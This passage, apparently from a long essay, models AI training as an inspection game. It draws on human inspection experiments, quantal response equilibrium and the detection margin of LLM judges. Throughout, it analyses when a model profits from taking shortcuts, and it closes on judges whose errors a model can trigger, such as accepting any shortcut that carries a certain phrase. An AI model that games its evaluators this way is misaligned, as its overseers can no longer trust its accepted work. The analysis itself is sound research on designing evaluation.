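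Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10, and the other half were inspectors. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it revealed a theft. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in another 15. About half the participants started with the light punishment and half with the heavy one. The computer formed new groups every round.

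In the Nash equilibrium, people steal 50% of the time under either punishment, and the inspection rate drops from 83% under the light punishment to 20% under the heavy one. The table gives the range that covers the middle half of the rounds.

| | Nash | Light punishment first | Heavy punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft, light punishment** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Theft, heavy punishment** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
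| **Inspection, light punishment** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspection, heavy punishment** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. A theory that ignored the inspectors would not predict this. But inspections fell by much less than the equilibrium predicts, and theft fell too.

As in matching pennies, quantal response equilibrium with independent and identically distributed errors predicts this pattern without estimating precision. Under the light punishment, the theft rate must be above 50% and the inspection rate between 50% and 83%. Under the heavy punishment, the theft rate must be below 50% and the inspection rate between 20% and 50%. Only about one in six combinations of theft and inspection rates satisfies each pair of conditions. The midpoints of all the observed ranges satisfy them, although those for the group that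 started with the heavy punishment are close to a limit.

The logit rule with a single precision fits the exact figures less well. With a precision of 0.1 per point, it predicts 55% theft and 51% inspection under the light punishment, and 34% theft and 46% inspection under the heavy one. These predictions are close to the results for people who started with the light punishment, except that the predicted inspection rate under the heavy punishment is somewhat too high. People who started with the heavy punishment stole more than the rule predicts under both punishments.

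Rauhut and Junker explained their results with computer simulations in which each agent estimated the other side's behaviour from its own experience. Without noise, the rates of stealing and inspection matched the Nash equilibrium on average but swung widely around it. Adding noise only to the agents' estimates of how often the other side stole or inspected never reproduced the human pattern. The simulations did reproduce it when noise was added to the whole decision and carried about half the weight. This version is a quantal response with errors drawn from a uniform distribution, except that the agents react to past rounds and need not be in equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

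*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same two effects, also with 196 people, so it probably describes the same experiment rather than a replication. It adds that people learned only slowly in this game.

The matching test is to change what inspectors earn. In the Nash equilibrium, a bigger reward for catching offenders reduces offences but leaves the inspection rate unchanged. With noisy players, it should reduce offences and increase inspections. In the rater's game at λ = 1 and L = 4, doubling b from 4 to 8 lowers shortcuts from 26% to 19% and raises checking from 51% to 62%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports an experiment with 200 people in which theft fell and inspections rose when inspectors had stronger incentives. Together, the experiments show that players on both sides respond to their own payoffs, which the Nash equilibrium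 does not allow.

Besides noisy choice, chance events in small populations could explain why penalties reduce crime. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, citizens and inspectors occasionally copy someone who has just done better. In an infinite population, the rates of crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the Nash equilibrium, but in a finite one, chance eventually leads to a state where either everyone or no one is a criminal. A very heavy penalty makes the crime-free outcome more likely.

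The two accounts differ on moderate penalties. In quantal response equilibrium, every increase in the penalty reduces offences. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, and moderate ones work worst. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, theft was most common when the penalty was barely above the gain. This favours quantal response, but the experiment lasted only 15 rounds, which is a short time for one strategy to take over a population.

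### Fines and rewards at the employer's discretion

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) recruited 178 people at the University of Nottingham to play in fixed pairs, one as employer and the other as employee, for at least 70 rounds. An employee earned 20 points for working, 35 for shirking without an inspection and 15 for shirking with one. If the employee worked, the employer earned 45 points without an inspection and 30 with one. If the employee shirked, the employer earned 5 without an inspection and 10 with one. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time.

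Some employers could also fine or reward the employee after each round. They could spend up to 5 points, and each point spent lowered or raised the employee's points by 3. In some groups they could do this only after an inspection, and in others at any time.

| | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| **No fines or rewards** | 70% | 46% |
| **Fines after an inspection** | 56% | 29% |
| **Fines at any time** | 55% | 29% |
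| **Rewards after an inspection** | 76% | 29% |
| **Rewards at any time** | 32% | 15% |

In a single round, a selfish employer would never pay to fine or reward, so the Nash prediction is 75% inspection and 75% shirking in every row. Without fines or rewards, the inspection rate was close to the prediction, but the shirking rate was far below it in every row.

Plain quantal response equilibrium fits the first row no better. Employees shirked 46% of the time, so inspecting earned an employer about 21 points on average and not inspecting earned about 27. An employer who makes mistakes but tends towards the better action would have inspected less than half the time, but these employers inspected 70% of the time.

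A default in favour of inspecting could explain this, and so could the long relationship, since an inspection today may discourage shirking tomorrow. The long relationship seems more likely, because Rauhut and Junker formed new groups every round and found rates much closer to the quantal response predictions. Which experiment resembles AI training depends on who decides whether to check. One contractor among hundreds has little influence on what the model does next month, so their position is more like a single round. A developer who sets the checking policy is like the Nottingham employer.

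The results with fines support the prediction that penalties reduce offences. When employers could fine only after an inspection, inspected shirkers lost an average of 6.3 points more than they would have under the rules of the basic game. If employees expected this, the Nash inspection rate would fall from 75% to 57%. The observed rate was 56%, although the drop from the 70% in the first row was not statistically significant. But the Nash equilibrium cannot explain the drop in shirking from 46% to 29%, which was statistically significant.

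Noise cannot explain why employers issued the fines. A fine costs the employer the same whoever receives it, so careless employers would have fined workers and shirkers alike. Employers fined workers in only 36 of 1,382 games. The fines also did not reform the employees who received them. Employees who had just received the maximum fine after an inspection shirked again in the next round about half the time, a rate similar to that of employees who had received no fine. Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that fines work mainly as a threat.

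Rewards worked best when employers could give them at any time. Employees who worked and were not inspected then received an average of 13 points on top of their 20, which left only 2 points to gain by shirking. This would be hard to copy with raters, because the Nottingham employers could tell from their own earnings whether an employee had worked, even without an inspection, while a rater who skims a program does not know whether the work was honest. Rewards given after an inspection are a closer comparison. They reduced shirking as much as fines did but required inspections in 76% of rounds.

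The choice between fines and rewards can matter even when the expected payoffs are identical. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, had online workers report the result of a virtual coin flip, where a lie could earn them 50 cents more than the truth. The chance of an audit was fixed, so workers had no inspector to outguess. Without audits, 24% of those who could gain by lying did so. The share was 10% when liars faced a 10% chance of a $1 fine, and 34% when honest workers had a 10% chance of a $1 reward.

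In both of these audit schemes, honesty paid 60 cents on average and lying paid $1. Any rule that uses only expected payoffs, including the logit rule, therefore predicts the same amount of lying in each. A default in favour of honesty could explain why most people told the truth even though lying paid more, but not why the reward was so much less effective than the fine. If human raters react similarly, two pay schemes with the same expected values of b and c could produce quite different amounts of checking.

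## When a noisy judge decides whether to accept

In the checking game, every check succeeded, and the rater's only mistake was to check too rarely or too often. A language-model judge usually reads every output it receives, so its mistakes are wrong verdicts. Suppose the model earns R if the judge accepts its output and nothing if the judge rejects it. Honest work costs the model k in effort, which is less than R, and a shortcut costs nothing. The judge earns s for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. (In this game s stands for the judge's stakes, not for the shortcut rate.)

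| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model works honestly** | model R − k, judge s | model −k, judge 0 |
| **Model takes a shortcut** | model R, judge 0 | model 0, judge s |

To begin with, suppose the judge can tell honest work from a shortcut. Under the logit rule, it still gives the wrong verdict with probability

ε = 1 / (1 + exp(λs))

Honest work then earns the model R(1 − ε) − k on average, and a shortcut earns it Rε. Honest work pays if R(1 − ε) − k is at least Rε, which means that

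ε ≤ (1 − k/R) / 2

If effort costs half the reward, the judge can be wrong up to 25% of the time. The error rate is 25% when exp(λs) = 3, so λs must be at least ln 3, or about 1.10. If effort costs 90% of the reward, the limit falls to 5% and λs must be at least 2.94.

A model that optimises perfectly switches abruptly between shortcuts and honest work at this limit. With k/R = 0.5 and λs = 1, the judge errs 27% of the time and the model always takes shortcuts. Raising the judge's stakes by 10% lowers the error rate to just under 25%, and the model always works honestly. Unlike in the checking game, honest work is stable here, because the judge saves nothing by being less attentive once the shortcuts have stopped.

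### The detection margin

Most evaluators make one kind of error more often than the other. With separate rates for false accepts and false rejects, honest work earns the model RJ − k more than a shortcut does, where

J = P(reject a bad output) − P(reject a good output) = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

Honest work is worthwhile if J ≥ k/R. J is the detection margin, also known as Youden's index, which William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, which gives the earlier limit. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) organises its training experiments by the same measure, but in its theory any J above zero is enough, because honest work takes no extra effort.

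Only the sum of the two error rates affects the model's choice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its J is 0.6, the same as for a judge that makes each error 20% of the time. A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers can still have a low J. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee recommendations, 99% of wrong recommendations are rejected, but so are 58% of correct ones, so J is only 0.41. If the effort of honest work offset half the reward, a model facing that overseer would do better to take shortcuts, even though 99% of them would be rejected, because honest work would be accepted too rarely to make up for the effort.

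### Judging from a signal

A judge normally has only evidence about quality, and the evidence can mislead. Suppose the judge receives a warning for 80% of shortcuts and 20% of honest outputs, and an all-clear for the rest. A judge that always followed this signal would have a J of 0.6.

A judge that is trying to give right verdicts should also consider how common shortcuts are. If x is the share of outputs that are shortcuts, Bayes' rule gives the probability m that an output with a warning is a shortcut:

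m = 0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2(1 − x))

For an all-clear, the 0.8 and the 0.2 are swapped. Rejecting is right with probability m and accepting with probability 1 − m, so rejecting earns the judge s(2m − 1) more on average. Under the logit rule, the judge rejects with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λs(2m − 1))). Goeree and colleagues use the term Bayesian quantal response equilibrium for equilibria like this one, in which players respond noisily to what they privately know.

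The table gives the results for λs = 4. J is 0.6 times the difference between the two rejection rates, because warnings are 60 percentage points more common after shortcuts than after honest work.

| Shortcuts among all outputs | Chance that a warning is right | Rejects after a warning | Rejects after an all-clear | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 18% | 2% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.28 |
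| 50% | 80% | 92% | 8% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 94% | 97% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0 |

Detection weakens as shortcuts become rarer, even if the signal stays equally accurate. When 10 outputs in 100 are shortcuts, 8 of them produce a warning, but so do 18 of the 90 honest outputs. Most warnings are therefore false alarms, so the judge is right to ignore most of them. Accepting everything has a lower error rate than following the signal (10% versus 20%), but it also has a lower J (0 versus 0.6).

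A judge that minimises its errors therefore does not maximise J. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out that choosing a threshold by J weights the two errors in a ratio that depends on how common the condition is. When 10% of outputs are shortcuts, maximising J treats a false accept as nine times as bad as a false reject.

People who search for rare things adjust in a similar way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including simulated baggage screening and medical images. People were more inclined to report no target when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias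 may have inflated the average. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some categorisation tasks do the opposite and apply a category more broadly as clear examples of it become rarer. A human rater who never learns which verdicts were wrong may therefore not become more lenient as shortcuts disappear.

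### Three equilibria

Now suppose the model optimises perfectly against this noisy judge, and k/R is 0.283. The model will mix honest work and shortcuts only if J equals k/R, which happens when either 20% or 80% of outputs are shortcuts. In the third equilibrium, all outputs are shortcuts.

At a shortcut rate of 20%, the judge rejects half of the outputs that come with a warning. Overall, it accepts 59% of shortcuts and rejects 12% of honest outputs. If shortcuts became rarer, the judge would ignore more warnings, J would fall, and shortcuts would have a higher expected payoff than honest work. If they became more common, the opposite would happen. Either way, the shortcut rate would move back towards 20%.

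At a shortcut rate of 80%, the judge rejects almost everything with a warning and half of what gets an all-clear. If the rate rose slightly, the judge would reject more of the work that gets an all-clear, which would lower J and encourage still more shortcuts. If it fell slightly below 80%, J would rise and the shortcut rate would keep falling until it reached 20%. The equilibrium at 80% is therefore unstable, provided that the model adjusts gradually and the judge keeps up with the changing shortcut rate.

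When all outputs are shortcuts, the judge rejects 98% of them whatever the signal. An honest output would take effort and have the same 2% chance of acceptance as a shortcut, so the model has no incentive to produce one. The judge has no incentive to change either, since 98% of its verdicts are right. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, analysed a similar trap in hiring, where employers who expect few qualified applicants from a group can leave its members with little reason to become qualified.

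In every equilibrium, the model takes shortcuts at least some of the time. If it never took one, the judge would treat every warning as a false alarm, so J would be zero and the model would gain by taking shortcuts.

### When noise raises the shortcut rate

Some of these results do not come from noisy reasoning. Kirstein (2009) analysed the same kind of game in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, with an enforcer who reasons without error but relies on an imperfect drug test. He also found three equilibria, called lenient, draconian and tyrannic, and showed that complete compliance is impossible. If the test is right 80% of the time and a right verdict is worth the same whether or not the athlete doped, then 20%, 80% and 100% of athletes dope in the three equilibria. These percentages are the same for any k/R below 0.6.

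The cost of effort does not affect these rates because a perfectly precise judge changes its behaviour only at two points. It accepts everything when fewer than 20% of outputs are shortcuts, follows the signal between 20% and 80%, and rejects everything above 80%. At exactly 20%, it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting after a warning, so it can reject just often enough to keep the model indifferent between making an effort and taking a shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar result for their automated auditor, in which the rate of aligned behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

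With a noisy judge, the cost of effort matters. The table shows the lower, stable shortcut rate for different values of λs. The payoffs are invented, and the percentages come from solving the equations above, not from an experiment or from Kirstein's paper.

| λs | k/R = 0.1 | k/R = 0.283 | k/R = 0.4 | k/R = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 31% | none | none |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 28% | none |
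| 8 | 14% | 20% | 23% | 32% |
| Infinite (precise judge) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

"None" means J never reaches k/R, so in the only equilibrium every output is a shortcut. For example, at λs = 4, J never exceeds 0.50.

When honest work takes little effort, noise in the judge's decisions lowers the shortcut rate. If 10% of outputs are shortcuts, a precise judge ignores every warning, but a noisy judge rejects 18% of the outputs that come with a warning. These rejections are mistakes from the judge's point of view, since most of the outputs are honest. But the judge rejects more often after a warning than after an all-clear, which gives the model a reason to work honestly.

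When honest work takes a lot of effort, noise raises the shortcut rate. With k/R = 0.4, the judge has to reject about two-thirds of the outputs that come with a warning. A precise judge is willing to do this once warnings are right half the time. A noisy judge does it only when warnings are right more often than that, so shortcuts have to be more common. The value of k/R above which noise raises the shortcut rate depends on λs. At λs = 4 this threshold is 0.283, and the shortcut rate there is 20%, the same as with a precise judge. At λs = 2 the threshold is 0.21, so with k/R = 0.283 noise raises the rate from 20% to 31%.

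Noise also changes what a penalty can achieve. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, found that when rational jurors have imperfect evidence, no punishment can push crime below a minimum rate, because convictions become too difficult when crime is rare. In the verdict game, a noisy judge removes this minimum. If a larger reward for acceptance brought k/R down to 0.01, the shortcut rate would be about 2% at λs = 4, but still 20% with a precise judge.

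Friedman and Wickelgren also found that better evidence lowers the minimum. Better evidence also helps when the judge is noisy. If the signal were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the shortcut rate would fall from 20% to 10% with a precise judge, and from 20% to 8% with a noisy judge at λs = 4 and k/R = 0.283.

Kirstein warns that a better test would raise the doping rate in the draconian equilibrium from 80% to 90%. But that equilibrium is the tipping point, so honest behaviour could then recover from a higher initial doping rate. Goeree and colleagues make a similar observation about the game in which two workers choose high or low effort. Lowering the cost of effort makes high effort less common at the unstable middle equilibrium, but it also enlarges the range of starting points that lead to high effort.

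Rewarding the judge more for catching shortcuts involves a trade-off. If a right rejection is worth nine times as much as a right acceptance, a precise judge with the 80% signal starts rejecting after warnings once 2.7% of outputs are shortcuts, so the stable shortcut rate falls from 20% to 2.7%. But the same judge starts rejecting everything once shortcuts reach 31%, instead of 80%. A developer who began with a model that took shortcuts 40% of the time could end up with one that always takes them.

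### Judges that ignore how common shortcuts are

All of this assumes that the judge reacts to the share of shortcuts, but language models do so unreliably. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that when models were told what share of a set of texts was written by AI, those with only initial training adjusted too little, and some with further training adjusted too much. The size of the adjustment also depended on the wording. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples when given new context, though they were more likely to change it on unfamiliar material.

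A judge may also have no way of knowing what share of the items is harmful. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small language models find harmful sentences. When given one sentence at a time, the models often flagged far more sentences than were harmful. LLaMA-3 caught 98% of toxic comments but wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.68. J was almost the same whether toxic comments made up 11% of the set or half of it, as expected when the model isn't given the rest of the set. When LLaMA-3 was given many sentences in one prompt, the share it flagged was closer to the true share, but it missed more of the harmful ones.

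Ignoring the share of shortcuts can be an advantage. A judge that always follows the 80% signal keeps a J of 0.6 however rare shortcuts become. Honest work is then the better choice whenever k/R is below 0.6, so a model that optimises perfectly never takes a shortcut. However, the judge rejects 20% of honest outputs even when there are no shortcuts.

Human enforcers may find it hard to keep to such a policy. The legal scholar Steven Shavell argued that appeals court judges should not draw conclusions from the fact that someone has appealed. Kirstein replies that rational judges will draw them anyway and find acceptable wording for the result. A language-model judge that sees each output separately, with no record of earlier cases, can keep to the policy more easily. Retraining it on recent outputs could remove this advantage, because the new training data would reflect how common shortcuts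 had become.

### Errors that depend on more than quality

The verdict game gives every shortcut the same chance of acceptance. Real judges can treat two equally bad outputs differently, for instance when one comes with a convincing explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examines this weakness in 14 judges. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the record of steps attached to a recommendation changes how readily language models reject it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such differences by letting a judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs.

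An average J can hide shortcuts that the judge often accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of honest outputs, 20% of ordinary shortcuts and 70% of shortcuts with a convincing explanation. If one in ten of the shortcuts in a test set has such an explanation, the measured false-accept rate is 25% and J is 0.55. With k/R = 0.5, honest work appears to be the better choice. But for a model that always adds the explanation, J is 0.1, and shortcuts are a much better choice than honest work.

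## Three views of what evaluator error is

A judge may pass well-explained shortcuts more often than unexplained ones for several reasons. Reading a long explanation closely may take more effort than a correct verdict is worth to the judge, or the judge may wrongly believe that bad work rarely comes with a good explanation. The reason may not matter to a developer who trains a model against that judge, since the model will learn to write explanations either way.

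These reactions correspond to three broader views. On the noise view, evaluators make mistakes mainly when the mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly. On the bias view, they hold false beliefs or lean in a consistent direction, and higher stakes don't necessarily correct this. On the trigger view, the cause of an error matters less than whether a trained model can find the error and trigger it repeatedly.

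### Errors as noise that responds to payoffs

Researchers who train AI systems on human choices usually adopt the noise view, at least as a working assumption. They call a rater who follows the logit rule Boltzmann-rational, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. For comparisons between two answers, the logit rule is the Bradley–Terry rule with the difference in quality multiplied by a precision, β. Researchers call β the rationality parameter.

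If raters behave like this, their mistakes are useful. Suppose A is slightly better than B and 60% of raters prefer it. Out of a thousand raters, most will almost certainly choose A, and the size of the majority shows how much better A is. If raters never made mistakes, they would all choose A, and the developer would learn only that it was better.

The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay offered a reason why people might follow the logit rule in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their decision-maker does not know what each option is worth but can find out as much as she likes. In return, she gives up some payoff in proportion to the information she gains, measured as the expected fall in her uncertainty. If she gives up 1/λ per unit of information, her best plan is to follow the logit rule with a default, with each action's true worth as its payoff. The default for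 each action is now set by how often she chooses it across all the cases she meets, so it is no longer a free number. If the options look alike before she pays attention, the defaults are equal and the plain logit rule follows.

In the earlier derivation of the default, a player gave up payoff for every departure from the default, in proportion to the relative entropy. The average penalty over many cases is smallest when the default equals the player's average behaviour. It then exactly equals the payoff the player gives up for the information that its choices reflect.

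For a rater who earns s for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one, this rule implies that an acceptance and a rejection are each wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λs)), provided the rater reads the outputs with any care. At λs = 2, that is 12%. If 20% of outputs are bad, this rater passes 53% of the bad ones and fails 2% of the good ones. Doubling s cuts these rates to 7% and 0.4%. At the original stakes, if fewer than 12% of outputs were bad, the rater would pass everything unread, because doing so would be wrong less than 12% of the time.

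So a rater who lets half the bad work through may be using their time sensibly, and a developer could get better verdicts by paying more for them or making outputs easier to check. This version of the theory is also harder to fit to arbitrary data, because the share of bad outputs and the effort that checking takes determine the default.

### How noise can help a user with several AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) applies the logit rule to a person who takes advice from several AI systems. In one example, a doctor consults medical models whose sponsors each want their own drug prescribed. None of the models shares the doctor's aims exactly. But a prescription gained by one sponsor is lost by another, so if all the sponsors take part, their biases cancel out and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

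In the general model, the user's utility u(a, y) depends on her action a and on a state of the world y that she does not know. Adviser i has its own utility, U_i(a, y), which also depends on what the user does. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, after adding a constant c, comes within ε of the user's in every case:

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

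The weights w_i cannot be negative, and they add up to 1.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model score moral scenarios using 100 rewordings of a prompt, and compared the results with the scores from the original prompt. The best weighted average had about half the squared error of the best single rewording. With film ratings by real people as the target, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average of the film scores did worse than the best single rewording, so the improvement depended on the weights.

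In this game, each provider first commits to a rule for how its model will respond in any conversation. The user then talks to each model separately, and in every round she honestly reports how much she expects each action to be worth. Finally, she picks an action by the logit rule. Only the user is noisy, because the providers choose their rules without error, in a Nash equilibrium with one another. The outcome is therefore not a quantal response equilibrium in McKelvey and Palfrey's sense.

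The proof works by comparing the equilibrium with what would happen if one provider switched to an honest rule. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching. If the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched, then the weighted average of the providers' utilities would be no higher after the switch than in equilibrium. That average is within ε of the user's own utility, apart from a constant, so the switch could raise her utility by at most 2ε. She therefore already does almost as well in equilibrium as she would with an honest adviser.

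Noise makes the outcome nearly the same whichever provider switches. Honest advice still leaves small errors in the user's estimates, and these errors can depend on which provider gave the advice. A user who always took the better-looking action might then prescribe one drug after one provider's switch and a different drug after another's, even if she saw almost no difference between the two drugs, and the providers might care a great deal which one she prescribes. Under the logit rule, small changes in her estimates cause only small changes in her choice probabilities. If no estimate moves by more than η, the probability of each action changes by a factor of at most exp(2λη).

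Let h be the largest error in the user's estimates after honest advice, and n the number of actions. Apart from a small allowance for conversations that fail, the user's expected utility falls short of what she could get with everyone's information by at most

2ε + 2h + (exp(4λh) − 1) + ln(n)/λ

The last term is the direct loss from the user's mistakes, which falls as she becomes more precise. The third term rises with precision, because her choices become more sensitive to small errors in her estimates. With two actions and h = 0.001, these two terms add up to 0.35 at λ = 2, 0.11 at λ = 13 and 0.50 at λ = 100. A very precise user therefore gets a weaker guarantee than a moderately precise one, though not necessarily a worse outcome.

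The guarantee also depends on a long conversation. Collina and colleagues assume that the user's information and the advisers' are substitutes, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. Under this assumption, they use earlier theorems to show that honest conversation reduces the errors. But with two actions and a 1% chance of failure, those theorems guarantee an h of 0.001 only after about 6 × 10²⁶ rounds. Real conversations may work much faster than this worst case, but the result is still better evidence that noise can help in principle than that any particular user is safe.

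Collina and colleagues prove that even a user who makes no mistakes can get such a result. If she tests all the models first and then uses only the best one, she comes within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. They also point out that a user could adopt the logit rule on purpose, as a commitment that changes how the providers behave. A developer could likewise program an automated judge to follow the rule.

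### Errors as bias and mistaken belief

Doctors make systematic mistakes even when the stakes are high. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a doctor who gives too much weight to an initial diagnosis of asthma and discounts later evidence of heart failure. The doctor may be trying as hard as possible. On the bias view, higher stakes can make people act more firmly on their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

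Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, offers a version in which people make no mistakes in choosing. In a noisy belief equilibrium, each player takes the best action given a belief about how likely the other player is to take a particular action, but that belief varies randomly around the truth. It is as likely to be too high as too low, and it tends to rise when the true probability rises.

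For example, a rater might judge how common shortcuts are from the last five outputs they checked. In the checking game with b = 4 and c = 1, checking is worthwhile if more than 25% of outputs are shortcuts, so this rater checks after finding at least two in the sample. If the true rate is 25%, that happens 37% of the time. Doubling both b and c changes nothing, because the threshold stays at 25%. Doubling b alone lowers the threshold to 12.5%, so the rater checks after finding just one, which happens 76% of the time at the same true rate. Friedman notes that a sampling model of this kind approximately satisfies his conditions.

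With noisy beliefs, people can therefore respond to incentives without becoming more accurate whenever all the payoffs grow. Friedman proves that noisy beliefs also produce the own-payoff effect in games like matching pennies. Predicting that effect is one of the main successes of quantal response equilibrium. The two theories allow exactly the same behaviour within any single game of this type, so we can tell them apart only by comparing behaviour across games, for instance before and after multiplying all the payoffs.

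He also shows that the logit formula is not the only rule sensitive to scale. If adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change a regular quantal response rule's predictions, then multiplying the payoffs can leave those predictions almost unchanged only if the rule predicts nearly random behaviour in every game.

The assumption that beliefs are right on average may not hold. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked people for their beliefs directly and found systematic bias as well as noise in both beliefs and choices.

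One likely bias is underestimating the other player. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players at level 0 choose at random, and those at level 1 choose the best response to level 0. Players at each higher level know the relative frequencies of all the lower levels but believe that nobody else has reached their own level.

In the programming game described at the start, a level-0 model takes shortcuts half the time. A level-1 rater expects this and checks everything. A level-1 model responds to a rater who checks half of its outputs, which is enough to make shortcuts worse than honest work, so it works honestly. If level-1 models are one and a half times as common as level-0 models, a level-2 rater expects shortcuts in 20% of outputs. That is below the 25% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the rater skims. A model trained against such raters could learn to take shortcuts all the time,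 a possibility the level-2 rater does not consider.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, combine this kind of belief with noisy choice. Each player follows the logit rule with their own precision, but cannot imagine players whose precision exceeds some limit. More precise players have higher limits and so more accurate beliefs. Rogers and colleagues support this truncated quantal response equilibrium with evidence that people overrate their relative skill. They also argue that someone who could work out what a more skilled player would do would usually start playing that way themselves.

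The truncated model turns into the cognitive hierarchy as everyone except the random players becomes perfectly precise. Higher stakes act like higher precision, so very high stakes would remove the random mistakes but not the false beliefs, and the level-2 rater would always skim. In their experiments, Rogers and his co-authors found downward-looking beliefs in some games but not all.

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) go further and drop the requirement that beliefs match behaviour. They consider it inconsistent to assume that players who make mistakes can solve the equations of quantal response equilibrium, which usually have no exact solution. They also object to the theory's assumption that all players have the same beliefs, which they say any experiment that measures beliefs will contradict.

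Their alternative uses only rankings. Players must choose an action more often the higher they believe its expected payoff to be, and their beliefs must rank the actions in the same order as the true probabilities would. Suppose that 30% of outputs are shortcuts and that checking is the better action when more than 25% are. A rater who thinks that 90% are shortcuts satisfies the second condition, because checking is better at both 30% and 90%, but a rater who thinks that 20% are shortcuts does not.

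In this theory, people's beliefs can stay badly wrong indefinitely without giving them a reason to change what they do. But the theory is vague, because *M Equilibrium* allows a range of choice probabilities without specifying where in the range people will be. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises these ranges as "unrealistically large even in simple games". Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves the range unchanged, so the theory doesn't predict whether errors shrink at higher stakes.

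### A separate rationality parameter for each annotation

These theories concern beliefs about the other player, but a rater is often wrong about the answer itself. In one psychology experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model trained on choices like these would learn to make the same mistake.

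*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tries to deal with this by giving every annotation its own β. A language-model judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

turns this into a weight. The threshold θ sets how likely a bias has to be before the choice loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

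The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. A rater who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps almost full weight, which matters because correct answers to misleading questions are especially informative. The experiments used test questions designed to reveal cognitive biases, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted weights picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without them.

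A low β can only reduce the weight given to a biased choice. At β = 0, the choice gives no information about quality, and describing a rater who is reliably wrong would take a negative β. If every rater falls for the Linda problem, the developer can learn almost nothing with this method. The judge that detects bias can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find such cases and reverse the judge's estimates.

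### Errors that a model can trigger

Developers who worry about reward hacking often care less about why an evaluator fails than about how a model can exploit the failure. Programs that check a model's work have no stakes or beliefs, but Gupta and Joshi's survey found that they make errors too. On the trigger view, a fault in a program and a bias in a person are equally serious if a model can exploit them equally well.

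Two judges might both accept 80% of honest work and about 10.5% of shortcuts. The first accepts every shortcut with the same probability. The second accepts 10% of ordinary shortcuts and every shortcut that contains a certain phrase.

| | Share of outputs before training | First judge accepts | Second judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Ordinary shortcut** | 19.9% | 10.5% | 10% |
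| **Shortcut with the phrase** | 0.1% | 10.5% | 100% |

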